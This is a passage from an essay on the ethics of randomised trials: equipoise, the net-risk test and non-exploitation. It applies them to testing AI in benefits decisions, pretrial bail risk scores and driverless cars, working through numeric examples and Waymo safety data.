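Most trials include procedures that don't benefit participants, such as extra blood tests and scans. Weijer and Paul Miller deal with these through components analysis, which Bernabe, van Thiel and colleagues (2012) describe in *The risk-benefit task of research ethics committees*. The committee sorts a trial's procedures into therapeutic ones, which might directly benefit participants, and non-therapeutic ones, which only produce data. A therapeutic procedure must satisfy clinical equipoise and be consistent with competent care, and its risks must be reasonable given its possible benefits to participants. For a non-therapeutic procedure, the risks must be as low as good science allows and reasonable given the knowledge to be gained. The committee must not use the benefits of one procedure to justify the risks of another.

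Miller and Brody argue that components analysis gives conflicting verdicts on the same risk. They compare two studies of people with major depression. In one, participants go without treatment for six weeks while researchers scan their brains to learn how the illness works. The other tests a new drug for six weeks against a placebo, and the placebo group also goes untreated. Both untreated groups run the same risk of getting worse. Components analysis rules out the placebo group because it violates equipoise, but it might permit the brain study if the knowledge is valuable enough. If anything, the drug trial should be easier to justify, because people who take a placebo sometimes feel better.

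In the *BMJ* debate, Rid and Miller gave a similar example from heart disease. Researchers studying stents for angina may thread a catheter into a participant's heart just to measure whether an artery has narrowed again. Supporters of equipoise accept this procedure, which has risks and no medical purpose, if the science requires it, but they would not accept a placebo in a trial of an angina drug even if the science required that too. Rid and Miller see no reason to treat harm from an added procedure differently from harm from a withheld treatment, as long as the risk is acceptable.

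A defender could restore consistency by also banning any research procedure that compromises a participant's health. Miller and Brody think this would ban too much. Researchers sometimes bring on a few hours of depressive symptoms in people who have recovered from depression, or infect healthy volunteers with a treatable disease to test a vaccine. Miller and Brody consider both acceptable if the science is good, the volunteers consent, and the researchers monitor them carefully.

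Paul Miller and Weijer reply that sick people are owed a duty of care. London has some sympathy for this, but points out that such a duty separates sick participants from healthy ones, not therapeutic procedures from non-therapeutic ones. He instead distinguishes basic interests from merely personal ones. On his view, researchers may give a placebo to someone with hay fever or a bald patch, even though effective treatments exist, because going without treatment does not threaten that person's ability to run their life.

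London is stricter for serious conditions, but he does not ban placebos outright. Where an effective treatment exists, he would still permit a placebo if no other feasible design could answer the question and the risk was no greater than society accepts in comparable public service, such as volunteer firefighting. This brings him close to the critics, who would also sometimes allow an arm that is known to be worse. They differ mainly in how they would limit the risk. London would compare it with other risks that people take for the common good, while the critics leave more to a committee's judgement.

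### What the critics propose instead

Miller and Brody call their alternative non-exploitation. They accept that research is partly justified on utilitarian grounds, since it exposes a few people to risk so that many others can benefit later. To keep this reasoning from justifying abuse, they add side constraints, which are limits that researchers must respect however much good a study would do.

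The critics take their constraints largely from *What Makes Clinical Research Ethical?* (Emanuel, Wendler and Grady, 2000), which sets seven requirements and does not include equipoise among them. A study must have social value and be scientifically valid. It must select participants fairly, so the benefits office could not run its trial only in the district where people are least likely to complain. Its benefits must justify its risks. An independent body must review it, participants must give informed consent, and researchers must continue to respect participants after they enrol, for example by letting them withdraw. Emanuel and colleagues describe informed consent as neither necessary nor sufficient for ethical research.

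Miller and Brody explain that the requirements of social value and scientific validity protect participants only by ruling out studies that lack them. If a study is worthless or badly designed, no risk is justified, even with consent. Even great social value does not justify a risk that would otherwise be unacceptable. This is sensible, but participants' protection then depends mostly on the requirement about risks and benefits, the only one of the seven that directly limits how much harm researchers may ask a willing participant to risk. Miller and Brody admit that their account of exploitation is thin.

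The bioethicist Lynn Jansen argued in 2005 that taking non-exploitation seriously could lead to extreme measures, such as drafting people into research. She called trials that violate equipoise "bad deal trials". Miller and Brody reply that she assumes what she needs to prove by calling them that. Whether a trial is a bad deal depends on its design, its setting and participants' reasons for joining, and some people may reasonably accept six weeks on a placebo. Their reply answers the claim that every such trial exploits people, but it does not help a committee identify the ones that do.

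### The net-risk test, with numbers

David Wendler and Franklin Miller proposed the net-risk test as a procedure for committees. A net risk is a risk of harm that the expected benefits to the same participant do not make up for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three kinds. An absolute net risk comes from a procedure whose benefits do not justify its risks, such as a blood test done only for research. A relative net risk arises when a treatment is worth having but worse than an available alternative, as when a trial compares a cheap drug with a more expensive, somewhat more effective one. An indirect net risk arises when one treatment makes another less effective. *Three Steps to Protecting Pediatric Research Participants from Excessive Risks* explains that any net risk is a reason not to proceed in ordinary care, but a sufficiently low one may be acceptable in research.

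As Bernabe and colleagues describe it, a committee using the test first checks that researchers have reduced every risk as far as they can. For each procedure, it then checks whether the benefits to participants compensate for the remaining risks. If they do not, the committee decides whether the net risk is low enough and whether the procedure's social value justifies it. Finally, it adds up the net risks and checks that the total is not excessive.

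Suppose the benefits office has run a pilot with live applications. The AI wrongly refused about 9% of people who qualified, compared with 8% for caseworkers, and everyone who knows the work now believes the AI is slightly less accurate. Most of the eight-week wait was for medical reports, so the AI does not get applicants paid noticeably sooner. It would free staff for other work, though, and nobody knows how large the difference in accuracy would be in ordinary use or how many refused applicants would appeal. The office still has real questions to study, but it no longer has clinical equipoise.

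In a trial with 5,000 qualifying applicants in each arm, caseworkers would wrongly refuse about 400 and the AI about 450. If a wrongly refused person goes 20 weeks without money before an appeal succeeds, the 50 extra people lose 1,000 weeks of payments in all. The office could reduce this loss by acting on the findings of a panel of senior caseworkers, which is already going to re-examine every file. Suppose the panel catches 80% of wrongful refusals in both arms and the office corrects them within four weeks. Of the 50 extra people, 40 would then lose four weeks each and 10 would still lose 20, for a total of 360 weeks. Averaged over everyone in the AI arm who qualifies, the loss is about half a day per person.

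The AI offers these applicants nothing to offset the half-day, so the half-day is a relative net risk. If the medical reports arrived with the application and payment followed the decision, applicants in the AI arm would get their money nearly eight weeks sooner. That would far outweigh half a day on average, so the AI would pose no net risk to a typical applicant, although it would still make more mistakes than caseworkers. Without the faster payment, the committee must decide whether half a day is a low enough risk and whether the knowledge gained justifies it. It must then add the trial's other net risks, such as a half-hour survey and the chance that the company leaks applicants' bank records.

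Some applicants can face a much larger risk than the average. Suppose all 50 extra errors fall on the one applicant in ten with an irregular work history. The AI arm includes 500 such people, so their extra risk of a wrongful refusal is 10 percentage points, not 1. A committee that applied the net-risk test only to the average applicant would miss this. A committee using London's version of equipoise, which he applies person by person, would be more likely to notice it, but a committee could also run the net-risk test separately for each group.

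### How much the test settles

A further problem is that a qualifying applicant is better off joining the trial even if the AI decides her case, because the panel re-examines refusals in the trial and nobody does outside it. She can expect to lose about 11 days on average outside the trial, compared with about 4 in the caseworkers' arm and 4.5 in the AI arm. Annette Rid and Wendler later expanded the net-risk test to seven steps, one of which allows a committee to consider whether the benefits of other procedures in the study justify a net risk. Under that version, the panel's benefits could justify the AI's net risk.

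Components analysis forbids this kind of offsetting, and the benefits office example shows why someone might want it to. The office could provide the panel without the AI, and applicants would then do better still. If unrelated benefits can offset a net risk, researchers can get a poor arm approved by adding a generous benefit to it. But it would be odd to tell an applicant that a trial is too risky for her when joining it would more than halve her expected loss. It is probably sensible to count the panel's benefit when judging whether the trial exploits her, but not when judging whether the AI arm is worth its risks.

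Weijer and Paul Miller rejected the test in *Refuting the Net Risks Test* (2007). They had challenged the critics to find an alternative to components analysis that would protect participants, let research proceed, explain how doctors may offer trials to their patients, handle studies that mix different procedures, and set standards that committees can apply consistently. They concluded that the net-risk test met none of these five criteria. That seems too harsh, because *The Merits of Procedure-Level Risk-Benefit Assessment* finds that both components analysis and the net-risk test are more useful for identifying net risks than the conventional approach, and the criterion about doctors does not apply in the benefits office.

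The criterion about consistent standards is a more serious problem. The test requires a committee to decide whether a net risk is "sufficiently low", but it gives no figure for this and no scale for comparing weeks without money with the value of knowing how an AI performs. Two careful committees could agree on every number above and reach opposite decisions. According to the trade article *Should IRB role include risk-benefit analysis?*, Franklin Miller considers it unclear how to balance risks to participants against social benefits, and he and his co-researchers have argued against setting any limit in advance on permissible research risks. Yet Rid and Miller list absolute upper limits on risk among the protections that the net-risk framework provides. These positions seem incompatible unless a committee works out the upper limit case by case.

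Bernabe and colleagues criticise both methods for not separating four tasks: describing the risks and benefits, weighing them, reducing the risks, and making the decision. They recommend tools from decision theory, in which committee members give explicit weights to different outcomes. The office could then see whether two members disagreed about the AI's error rate or about how much those errors matter. A trial can resolve only a disagreement about the error rate. The office would still have to judge how much weight to give a week without money.

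Despite these gaps, the critics seem right that a trial should not be forbidden just because experts agree that one arm is slightly worse. An average loss of half a day, which the office can monitor and partly repair, is not obviously worse than other burdens that research imposes. Hey, London and Weijer concede that equipoise can be hard to assess, but they fairly object that its rivals are also hard to assess and demand more altruism from participants. Under equipoise, an applicant can at least know that she is not being given an option all the experts consider worse, whereas a critic has to explain to her why a committee thought her loss acceptable.

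### Courts, hiring, and people nobody asked

The critics' view is easy to apply outside medicine because it doesn't depend on a doctor's duties. A court might test whether judges make better bail decisions with an AI's advice, or a company might test an AI that screens job applicants. In either case, a committee can estimate the extra days in jail or the qualified candidates turned away, and try to reduce them. Components analysis is harder to apply in these settings. *Ethical issues posed by cluster randomized trials in health research* notes that it is unclear whether the method applies even to cluster trials in medicine. An AI that screens job applicants is not a therapy, and the company may be using it mainly to save money, so it is hard to say which standard should apply. London's version of equipoise also avoids this problem, so the difficulty of applying equipoise outside medicine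 is a stronger objection to Freedman's version than to London's. Policy equipoise also takes into account the duties to the public that courts and agencies have and private researchers lack.

Consent makes this view harder to apply to AI deployment. *Uncertainty and novel clinical trial designs in oncology* reduces non-exploitation to two conditions: participants do not face excessive risks, and they understand that they are volunteering for an experiment. The article also describes Søren Holm and colleagues' proposal on "randomisation risk", the risk of being assigned to an arm known or suspected to be worse. Researchers would have to inform participants fully about this risk and keep it below the level to which a person can reasonably consent. The benefits office would therefore have to tell applicants that the AI probably makes about one more mistake per hundred qualifying people than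 caseworkers do. Some would refuse, and those who stayed might not be typical of applicants as a whole.

Many organisations that deploy AI never ask the people affected. A job applicant may not know that an AI read her application, let alone that it was chosen at random to do so. Emanuel and colleagues do not treat consent as strictly necessary, so a trial without it may still be acceptable, but a committee should allow less risk. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, US regulations set no clear limit on the risks that consenting adults may take in research, but without special approval they allow research on children only if it offers a prospect of direct benefit or poses little more than minimal risk. If a similar limit applied to adults who had not been asked, the benefits trial would have difficulty meeting it. Although half a day sounds minimal, 10 extra people would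 still face 20 weeks without money, which is more than a minimal risk.

Equipoise looks more attractive when people have not volunteered for a trial. They have more reason to insist that nobody knowingly give them the worse option, because they have had no chance to decide that the research is worth it. Those who put permission first have to decide whether a trial can be acceptable at all when people cannot refuse.

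An organisation can avoid both the critics' requirements and equipoise by not calling its work research. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a hospital that gives half its nurses a checklist and compares the results. The hospital may need patients' consent if this counts as research, but may not if it counts as quality improvement. Jansen's *Pragmatic Clinical Research, Informed Consent, and Clinical Equipoise* defends the distinction between research and practice against a growing movement to blur it by building research into ordinary care. Companies already blur this distinction when they constantly adjust an AI that people depend on.

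## Policy equipoise: trials by courts and public agencies

Officials and social scientists usually run the trials in courts and benefits offices, and they do not owe participants a doctor's duty of care. Freedman's argument for equipoise starts from that duty, so it gives them no reason to avoid assigning people to an arm that everyone knows is worse. Douglas MacKay offers a different reason in *The Ethics of Public Policy RCTs* (2018), based on what governments owe their residents.

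MacKay begins with Rebecca Kukla's 2007 argument that researchers have duties of justice simply as human beings. Kukla derived the minimum standards principle from these duties. Under this principle, researchers should not run a study unless, as far as they know, participants in every arm get care at least as good as the local *de jure* standard. That standard is the care that people in a region ought to be able to get, given the region's resources, regardless of what its government provides.

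MacKay objects that this argument works only where people can already get what they are entitled to. If a town ought to have a clinic but has none, a researcher who tests an inferior treatment there doesn't deprive anyone of care they would otherwise get. To condemn her, Kukla would have to hold her responsible for supplying the missing care, which is a lot to ask of someone just because she does research.

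### From duties of justice to a rule for trials

MacKay argues that governments, unlike researchers, owe residents certain goods and outcomes, such as personal security, schooling and health care, and so must adopt policies that deliver them. But a government may not spend so much on one of these duties that it fails in the others, and it may not violate people's rights in fulfilling them. For each outcome, it therefore owes residents the most effective known policy that respects their rights and that a government could sustain if it raised and divided its money justly. MacKay calls this the best proven, morally and practically attainable and sustainable policy, or "best proven policy" for short.

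A government that owes people the best proven policy cannot give some of them a worse one just because it is running an experiment. Policy equipoise therefore allows such a government to conduct or authorise a trial only if each arm is either in equipoise with the best proven policy or known to be more effective. An arm is in equipoise with that policy if experts have no evidence about which works better, or reasonably disagree about it.

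This is looser than Freedman's rule because it compares each arm with a minimum rather than with the other arms. A government may therefore test a policy it knows is better but can't afford for everyone, perhaps to learn whether it is worth making cheaper.

Researchers who take public money or need official permission act as the government's agents, so they must follow the same rule even if officials would approve something worse. The rule doesn't cover trials that have nothing to do with justice, such as a test of traffic regulations. It also doesn't cover a trial that a charity pays for itself and can run without permission. It would cover the benefits office and a court, but probably not a company testing an AI that screens job applicants.

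Many governments do not provide the best proven policy. MacKay thinks a trial that offers participants less than this still wrongs them, but that the value of the research can outweigh the wrong under four conditions:

- No other design could answer the question.
- No arm is known to be worse than what residents get now.
- Residents are unlikely to get the best proven policy soon.
- The government is likely to adopt the new policy if it beats the current one.

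An agency running such a trial must also lack the power or money to provide the best proven policy itself. Suppose the government could afford enough caseworkers to decide every benefit claim in two weeks, but the benefits office takes eight weeks. A trial comparing the AI with the office's current process might be acceptable, but only if the office's managers could not hire those caseworkers themselves.

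### Homebase

New York City's Homebase programme helps households at risk of homelessness. A case manager may offer money for rent arrears or a deposit, help with benefits or finding work, or a referral to a lawyer. Between June and September 2010, after the programme had run for six years, the city's Department of Homeless Services and the research firm Abt Associates enrolled 415 eligible households in a trial. They randomly assigned 208 to receive Homebase and 207 to go without it. Critics objected that the city was denying people help that worked.

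The city had some evidence that Homebase worked. Shelter entry had risen more slowly in six districts with Homebase than in six similar districts without it, and more than 90% of the households Homebase served had stayed out of shelters for a year. MacKay counts both as evidence, but the 90% figure is weak on its own, because many of those households might have stayed out of shelters without help.

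MacKay leaves open whether the trial met policy equipoise, which depends on whether Homebase was the best proven policy. The trial did not violate the principle if experts could reasonably doubt that Homebase was better than nothing, or if even a just city could not have afforded it for everyone eligible. Otherwise, the department and Abt Associates both acted wrongly. The four conditions would not have excused them, because those conditions are for testing a new policy that might improve on the current one, and this trial would have been testing the best proven policy itself.

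The city was already turning away about 1,500 households a year for lack of funds, and the trial did not increase that number. But MacKay holds that a shortage of money is no excuse if the shortage is unjust. An agency that wants to replace its staff with AI will often say that it can't afford enough staff. To judge that claim, someone has to decide how much money the agency ought to have. MacKay suggests drawing the principles for that decision from a democracy's constitution, statutes and court decisions. This is reasonable, but those sources are unlikely to yield a specific amount.

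The households in the Homebase trial had consented, but not very freely, because those that declined could not get Homebase during the enrolment period. MacKay also argues that people often misjudge whether joining a trial is good for them, and that some trials may go ahead without consent, because governments can change their policies without asking each resident and because people who know they are in a trial may behave differently. Policy equipoise therefore has to provide protection that consent does not.

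### When one arm is better at some things

Homebase had one main goal, but most policies have several, and a trial arm can do better on one goal and worse on another. In *Policy Equipoise and Interventional Superiority*, MacKay admits that his first account ignored this problem, and he compares three views of what makes one arm superior overall.

On the dominance view, which MacKay adapts from London, one arm of a trial is superior only if experts can reasonably expect it to do better on every outcome that affects people's basic interests. MacKay tests this against a trial in Zambia, where a ministry gave poor households with a child under five about $12 a month and made a control group wait. Researchers already knew that such grants improve consumption, food security and school enrolment, but not how they affect children's health and nutrition. On the dominance view, the grant was therefore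 not superior to no grant, and the ministry could have withheld it from the control group even if it had plenty of money. MacKay thinks this is wrong because people have a strong claim to something known to reduce hunger. The view would also let researchers make almost any trial permissible by adding an outcome that nobody knows about.

On the advantage view, the superior arm is instead the one expected to do better on more outcomes. This gives the right answer in Zambia but treats every outcome as equally important and ignores the size of each effect. MacKay therefore defends the greatest value view, on which the superior arm is the one expected to achieve the more valuable set of outcomes, given how much each outcome matters and how large the effect is. On this view, adding an unknown outcome makes no difference, because it adds no expected value to either arm.

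Suppose everyone knows that the benefits office's AI gets approved applicants their money eight weeks sooner than caseworkers do, but wrongly refuses 9 in 100 qualifying people, while caseworkers wrongly refuse 8. The dominance view permits a trial because neither arm is better on both outcomes, and the advantage view permits it because each arm is better on one. On the greatest value view, the AI saves 91 of every 100 qualifying people eight weeks each, a total of 728 weeks, while one extra person loses the 20 weeks that a successful appeal takes. The AI is therefore superior unless a week lost to a wrongful refusal matters more than about 36 times as much as a week of ordinary waiting. If the AI is superior, the managers would have to justify assigning applicants to caseworkers.

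The greatest value view counts only effects that experts can reasonably expect. MacKay sets a high standard for such expectations, so equipoise can persist even if 70% of experts favour one arm. He has not yet said exactly what evidence would end it. In a post for 3ie, an organisation that supports evaluations of development programmes, he adds that a policy may succeed in a small trial and still be in equipoise at full scale, where ordinary staff carry it out. An AI that did well in a pilot with a hand-picked team would be in the same position.

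MacKay also no longer treats equipoise as necessary. When something is scarce and people have equally strong claims to it, a lottery can be fair even though everyone knows that the winners do better. The Zambian researchers defended their trial this way. The argument is less useful for AI because software is easy to copy. In the benefits office, however, caseworkers are scarce, so a lottery might be a fair way to share their time, provided the office could not reasonably hire more.

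### Bed nets and the missing profession

Marcos Picchio defends a limited role for policy equipoise in *What role should equipoise play in experimental development economics* (2025). Economists who run trials in poor countries often test things that clearly help people. Clinical equipoise would require them to be uncertain about whether insecticide-treated mosquito nets prevent malaria, when they already know that they do. Picchio thinks these economists don't need to meet that standard, because they don't have a doctor's duty to patients that could conflict with the trial. But government agencies do face a similar conflict, as do the economists who work with them.

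His example is an experiment that Jessica Cohen and Pascaline Dupas began in Kenya in 2007. They randomly assigned 16 public prenatal clinics to offer nets free or at one of several heavily subsidised prices, and kept four more clinics as controls. Experts disagreed about the price. Jeffrey Sachs and the World Health Organization favoured free nets, while William Easterly and a large charity thought people would be more likely to use a net they had paid for. The trial found that free distribution increased both uptake and use.

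Picchio concludes that the women were not treated unfairly, since nobody knew which pricing policy was best. This argument is convincing for the 16 clinics but doesn't obviously cover the four controls, because neither side in the dispute thought that women were better off without subsidised nets. A defence of including those four would need to appeal to scarcity or to MacKay's conditions for governments that fall short.

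Picchio also adds Freedman's requirement that a trial should be able to settle the disagreement. This is harder to meet in economics than in medicine, because some economists doubt that randomised trials can settle much. *Why it's time to stop considering Evidence-Based Policy and Evidence-Based Medicine...* argues that there cannot be a policy version of clinical equipoise, because medicine and social policy depend on different community structures. The argument has some merit, since doctors share a training and a licence, while the people who know about benefit decisions include caseworkers, statisticians, welfare lawyers and claimants, and no institution exists to bring them to a consensus. Policymakers may also be unwilling to admit doubt, which Petticrew, McKee and colleagues describe in *In search of social equipoise* (2013) as a major barrier to basing policy on evidence.

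The objection would defeat a policy version of Freedman's argument, which rests on professional consensus. MacKay instead bases his standard on the government's duties, and needs experts only to say what the evidence supports. A loose community of experts can sometimes do that, as it did with the nets. Where it can't, an agency could claim equipoise for almost any trial by finding someone who disagrees.

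### A risk score in Dane County

A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, tested whether a risk score helps a judge decide what to do with people who have just been arrested. The judge can release them on a signed promise to return to court or set cash bail, which they must deposit to get out. The score, called the Public Safety Assessment, is a simple points formula. It uses a person's age and criminal record, but not race or gender, to rate the risk that they will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A second formula turns the ratings into a recommendation for release or cash bail.

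The trial assigned cases from mid-2017 to the end of 2019, as Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) describe in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*. A court employee numbered cases in the order they arrived, and staff gave the judge a printout only in even-numbered cases. The printout contained the ratings, the recommendation and the record behind them. In every case the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and the lawyers sometimes added information about the person's job, family or history. Arnold Ventures, the foundation that had paid to develop the score, helped pay for the research.

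In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed 1,891 first arrests from the trial, about 40% of the cases enrolled. Across both arms, 18% of the people missed court, 25% faced a new criminal charge or arrest, and 5% faced one for violence. The judge set cash bail in 25.2% of cases without the score and 25.6% with it. Seeing the score made the judge agree with it slightly more often, but did not significantly change how often the judge was wrong. Imai and colleagues had earlier found hints that seeing the score made the judge more lenient with women and stricter with men rated as risky.

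Ben-Michael and colleagues count a decision as wrong if the judge releases someone who then offends or misses court, or sets cash bail for someone who would have done neither if released. Nobody can observe the second kind of mistake directly. Random assignment still lets researchers compare how often it occurs in each arm, because both arms should contain the same share of people who would neither offend nor miss court if released. If the arms are the same size and the judge releases 10 fewer such people in one of them, then 10 more people in that arm must have received needless bail.

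### Scoring an AI that decided nothing

No arm of the trial used the score alone to decide cases, but researchers could calculate its recommendation for every case, including those where the judge never saw it. They could then ask what would have happened if the court had followed that recommendation. The 943 cases in which the judge decided without the score divide as follows.

| | Score recommended release | Score recommended cash bail |
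|---|---|---|
| Judge released | 510 | 195 |
| Judge set cash bail | 89 | 149 |

In 659 cases the score and the judge agreed, so they were right or wrong together, and these cases do not show which was better. In 195 cases the judge released someone for whom the score recommended bail, and the records show how that person behaved. The comparison is uncertain only because of the remaining 89 cases, in which the judge set bail, the score recommended release, and nobody knows how the person would have behaved if released.

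Ben-Michael and colleagues calculate the best and worst results that the unknown cases allow. Suppose that 49 of the 195 people were later arrested, about the same rate as in the whole sample. The score would have been right about those 49 and wrong about the other 146, giving it 97 more errors than the judge. If none of the 89 unknown people would have offended, the score was right about all of them, and its excess falls to 8. If all 89 would have offended, the excess rises to 186. The true figure must lie between 8 and 186. The score therefore did worse than the judge even under the most favorable assumption, although chance could easily explain a gap of 8. The full method also uses the other arm of the trial and the details of each case to narrow the range.

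The analysis found that the score alone, which would have recommended cash bail for 36% of people, would have led to substantially more needless bail than the judge's decisions. It found no clear difference in the number of people wrongly released. When both kinds of mistake counted equally, the score's overall error rate was clearly higher than the judge's for violent crime. For missed court dates, the judge did clearly better only if a needless bail was at least 1.63 times as bad as a mistaken release.

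Ben-Michael and colleagues also gave the same background facts to Llama 3, an open language model from 2024, and told it to act as a Dane County judge. It too was harsher than the real judge and made more errors overall. This result is weak evidence about the models of late 2026, which are far stronger, and it is a limited test even of Llama 3, which was not given the police officer's account. But researchers can run a newer model on the same records without a new trial, so the method is very useful to a court considering such a model.

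The result mostly reflects how harsh the two algorithms were. If violent crime were the only concern and both kinds of mistake counted equally, releasing everyone would also outperform the judge, unless more than half of the people given cash bail would have committed a violent crime without it. The county could also make the score's recommendations more lenient by changing the formula that derives them from ratings.

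The design also makes it much easier to show that an AI is worse than a judge than to show that it is better. In the simple version above, where both mistakes count equally, the score would be certain to beat the judge only if it had correctly flagged more than 142 offenders (half of all 284 disagreements) among the 195 people the judge released. Ben-Michael and colleagues tried a wide range of weights for the two mistakes and found none for which the data showed the score to be better, but the design's asymmetry makes this weaker evidence against the score than it sounds.

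### What the estimate assumes

The estimate relies on the random assignment, and on the score affecting people's behaviour only through the judge's decision. The second assumption would fail if the judge told a defendant about the score and the defendant took it as a warning. The estimate also assumes that the score in one case does not affect decisions in others, although a judge who sees it in half of all cases might start to apply similar criteria in the rest. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses the Dane County data to simulate judges with various biases and study how those biases change the score's estimated effect.

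Replacing the judge requires the further assumption that people released by an AI would behave like those released by a judge. A promise to return to court may matter less to some people if they did not make it to a person. Analysis of old records cannot test this assumption, so testing it is one of the better reasons to run a trial with an AI-only arm.

The method also counts cash bail as correct for anyone who would have offended if released without it, even if bail would not have stopped them. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, try to fix this with data from a trial of the same score in Utah, covering 9,855 cases. They distinguish people bail would stop from offending, people it would not affect and people it would make worse, and let a court value each result differently.

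This requires the stronger assumption that researchers have seen everything that influenced both the judge's decision and the person's later behaviour. The assumption is more believable in Utah than in Dane County, because the Utah judges decided from written files without a hearing, and the researchers obtained those files. The Utah judges were also much harsher than the score recommended. Without seeing it, they set cash bail against its recommendation in 52.7% of all cases, compared with 9.4% in Dane County. With so many unknown outcomes, the simple best-and-worst calculation would leave a range of roughly 90 percentage points or more, which is too wide to inform a decision.

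### Would an AI-only arm be permissible?

Pretrial release affects both liberty and public safety, so policy equipoise applies to it. Suppose Dane County proposed a trial that used the score alone to decide some cases. If the best proven policy is to let the judge decide, the county would have to show that experts could reasonably doubt whether using the score alone is worse.

MacKay's three views lead to different conclusions here. The evidence suggests that the score is worse for liberty, because it leads to more needless bail, but its effect on safety is uncertain. On the dominance view, that uncertainty is enough to permit the trial. The advantage view favours the judge, who does better on the only outcome with a clear result. The greatest value view also favours the judge, because liberty matters a great deal and the score would recommend bail for roughly 11 more people in every 100.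 If experts accept the estimate, the AI-only arm fails the version of policy equipoise that MacKay defends. They might not accept it yet, because Ben-Michael and colleagues present their results as an illustration based on interim data. A committee using the net-risk test would instead ask whether the extra needless bail was a small enough risk, and days in jail for people who did not volunteer seem too serious to meet that test.

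The verdict applies only to this score and its formula, compared with this judge. A newer model that read the police account might not be known to be worse, and experts could hardly ever prove it better from the old records, so they could go on disagreeing until someone ran a trial. An AI that could only release people or pass them to the judge would not add any needless bail, though it might shift risk to the public. In Utah, where the score is far more lenient than the judges, experts could reasonably disagree about whether it would do worse alone, so policy equipoise might permit a trial arm there in which the score decides alone, even though it forbids one in Dane County.

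MacKay requires the best proven policy to respect rights, but he compares the arms of a trial with it only on effectiveness. An accurate AI could pass this comparison even if defendants have a right to a hearing before a judge. A government may not violate rights even in a policy trial, so a court would have to settle whether that right exists before it considered equipoise.

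## The case for deploying without a trial

Clinical equipoise, policy equipoise and non-exploitation are all standards for judging whether a proposed trial is justified. Another view focuses on the harm that people already do. Human drivers, doctors and officials make mistakes every day, and nobody demanded a trial before letting them work. On this view, human decision-making deserves no special protection just because it came first. Once an AI has a clearly better record, each month of delay harms people it could have spared, so anyone who wants to delay its deployment should have to justify doing so.

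Self-driving cars best support this view, because the AI decides alone and has a long record on real roads. In a December 2025 *New York Times* essay making this argument, the neurosurgeon Jonathan Slotkin pointed out that medical researchers sometimes end a trial early when the benefit is so large that they cannot justify withholding the treatment from the control group. "When an intervention works this clearly, you change what you do," he wrote. *AI vs. Human Drivers*, by the security technologist Bruce Schneier, quotes the passage at length.

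Slotkin's evidence came from Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent. In the NHPR radio interview *Why one trauma doctor sees self-driving cars as a 'public health breakthrough'*, he described data from about 100 million driverless miles, in which Waymo's cars had over 90% fewer crashes of the most serious types than human drivers. He thought people accept recklessness from human drivers as part of getting around but want robots to be perfect.

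In May 2026 Doximity, an online network for clinicians, published *An Open Letter from the Medical Community on America's Road Deaths*. Slotkin and the cardiologist Eric Topol organised it, and the 18 other founding signatories included surgeons, emergency doctors, nurses and a former US Surgeon General, Richard Carmona. More than 39,000 people died on American roads in 2024, and the signatories no longer accept that these deaths are treated with so little urgency. They cited 92% fewer serious crashes over 170 million Waymo miles, and asked states and cities to remove unwarranted barriers to driverless cars. They named New York and Massachusetts among the places blocking them. But they wanted deployment only "where the data supports it", with independent audits and planning for the drivers who would lose their jobs.

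Slotkin is an executive at Geisinger, a Pennsylvania health system, and a co-founder of Scrub Capital, a venture firm that invests in healthcare startups. According to Axios' *Doctors rally behind autonomous vehicles as public health issue*, he says neither he nor Topol is paid for this advocacy or has a financial interest in any self-driving car company. Schneier wrote that the essay sounded as if Waymo had paid for it, but gave no evidence that it had. It matters more that the data come from Waymo, whose employees also wrote the main peer-reviewed study the letter cites.

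### Waymo's record and the human benchmark

Waymo's newest figures cover 271.3 million miles in five urban areas, up to June 2026. The company publishes the percentage reductions in crashes and the number of crashes avoided, which can be used to calculate the approximate totals.

| Type of crash | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% |
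| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% |

There were only three serious crashes, but chance alone would not explain the difference. If the human figure is right, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction runs from about 85% to 99%.

To build the human benchmark, Waymo starts with police crash records and official estimates of miles driven in the counties where it operates. It keeps only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways. It counts each vehicle in a crash separately, because a collision between two human drivers belongs on both their records. It gives more weight to the districts where its own cars drive most, since dense districts have more crashes per mile. Finally, it raises the figure for injury crashes to account for the about 32% that people don't report to the police. Waymo must tell the federal government about every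 crash in which an airbag deploys or anyone alleges an injury, so its own count of these crashes should be nearly complete.

These adjustments make a large difference. Without the one for unreported crashes, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%, not 82%. The weighting by district probably matters even more. Waymo's benchmark for San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, or about 4.6 without the adjustment for unreported crashes. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) found a human rate of 1.27 for the whole San Francisco urban area. If the city's central streets are that much more dangerous, Waymo is right to weight them heavily, but outsiders have good reason to want a comparison that doesn't depend on the weighting.

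Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, read the reports of 736 crashes involving self-driving cars from several companies and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They did not weight the human crash figures by district or add unreported crashes to them. Over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, Waymo had 68% fewer reportable crashes per mile than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. The reduction in reportable crashes was only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin Waymo's rate was 3% higher than that of human drivers, though it was based on two crashes.

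In both comparisons, some differences remain between Waymo's driving and people's. Henry Liu, an engineering professor at the University of Michigan, objects that Waymo has mostly driven on slow urban streets. Teoh and colleagues found that nearly half of Waymo's crashes were on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. None of Waymo's cities gets much snow. The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so it understates how well people can drive.

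*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes an analysis of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers in general and 90% fewer than people driving the latest models, so the age of the cars seems to explain little of the difference.

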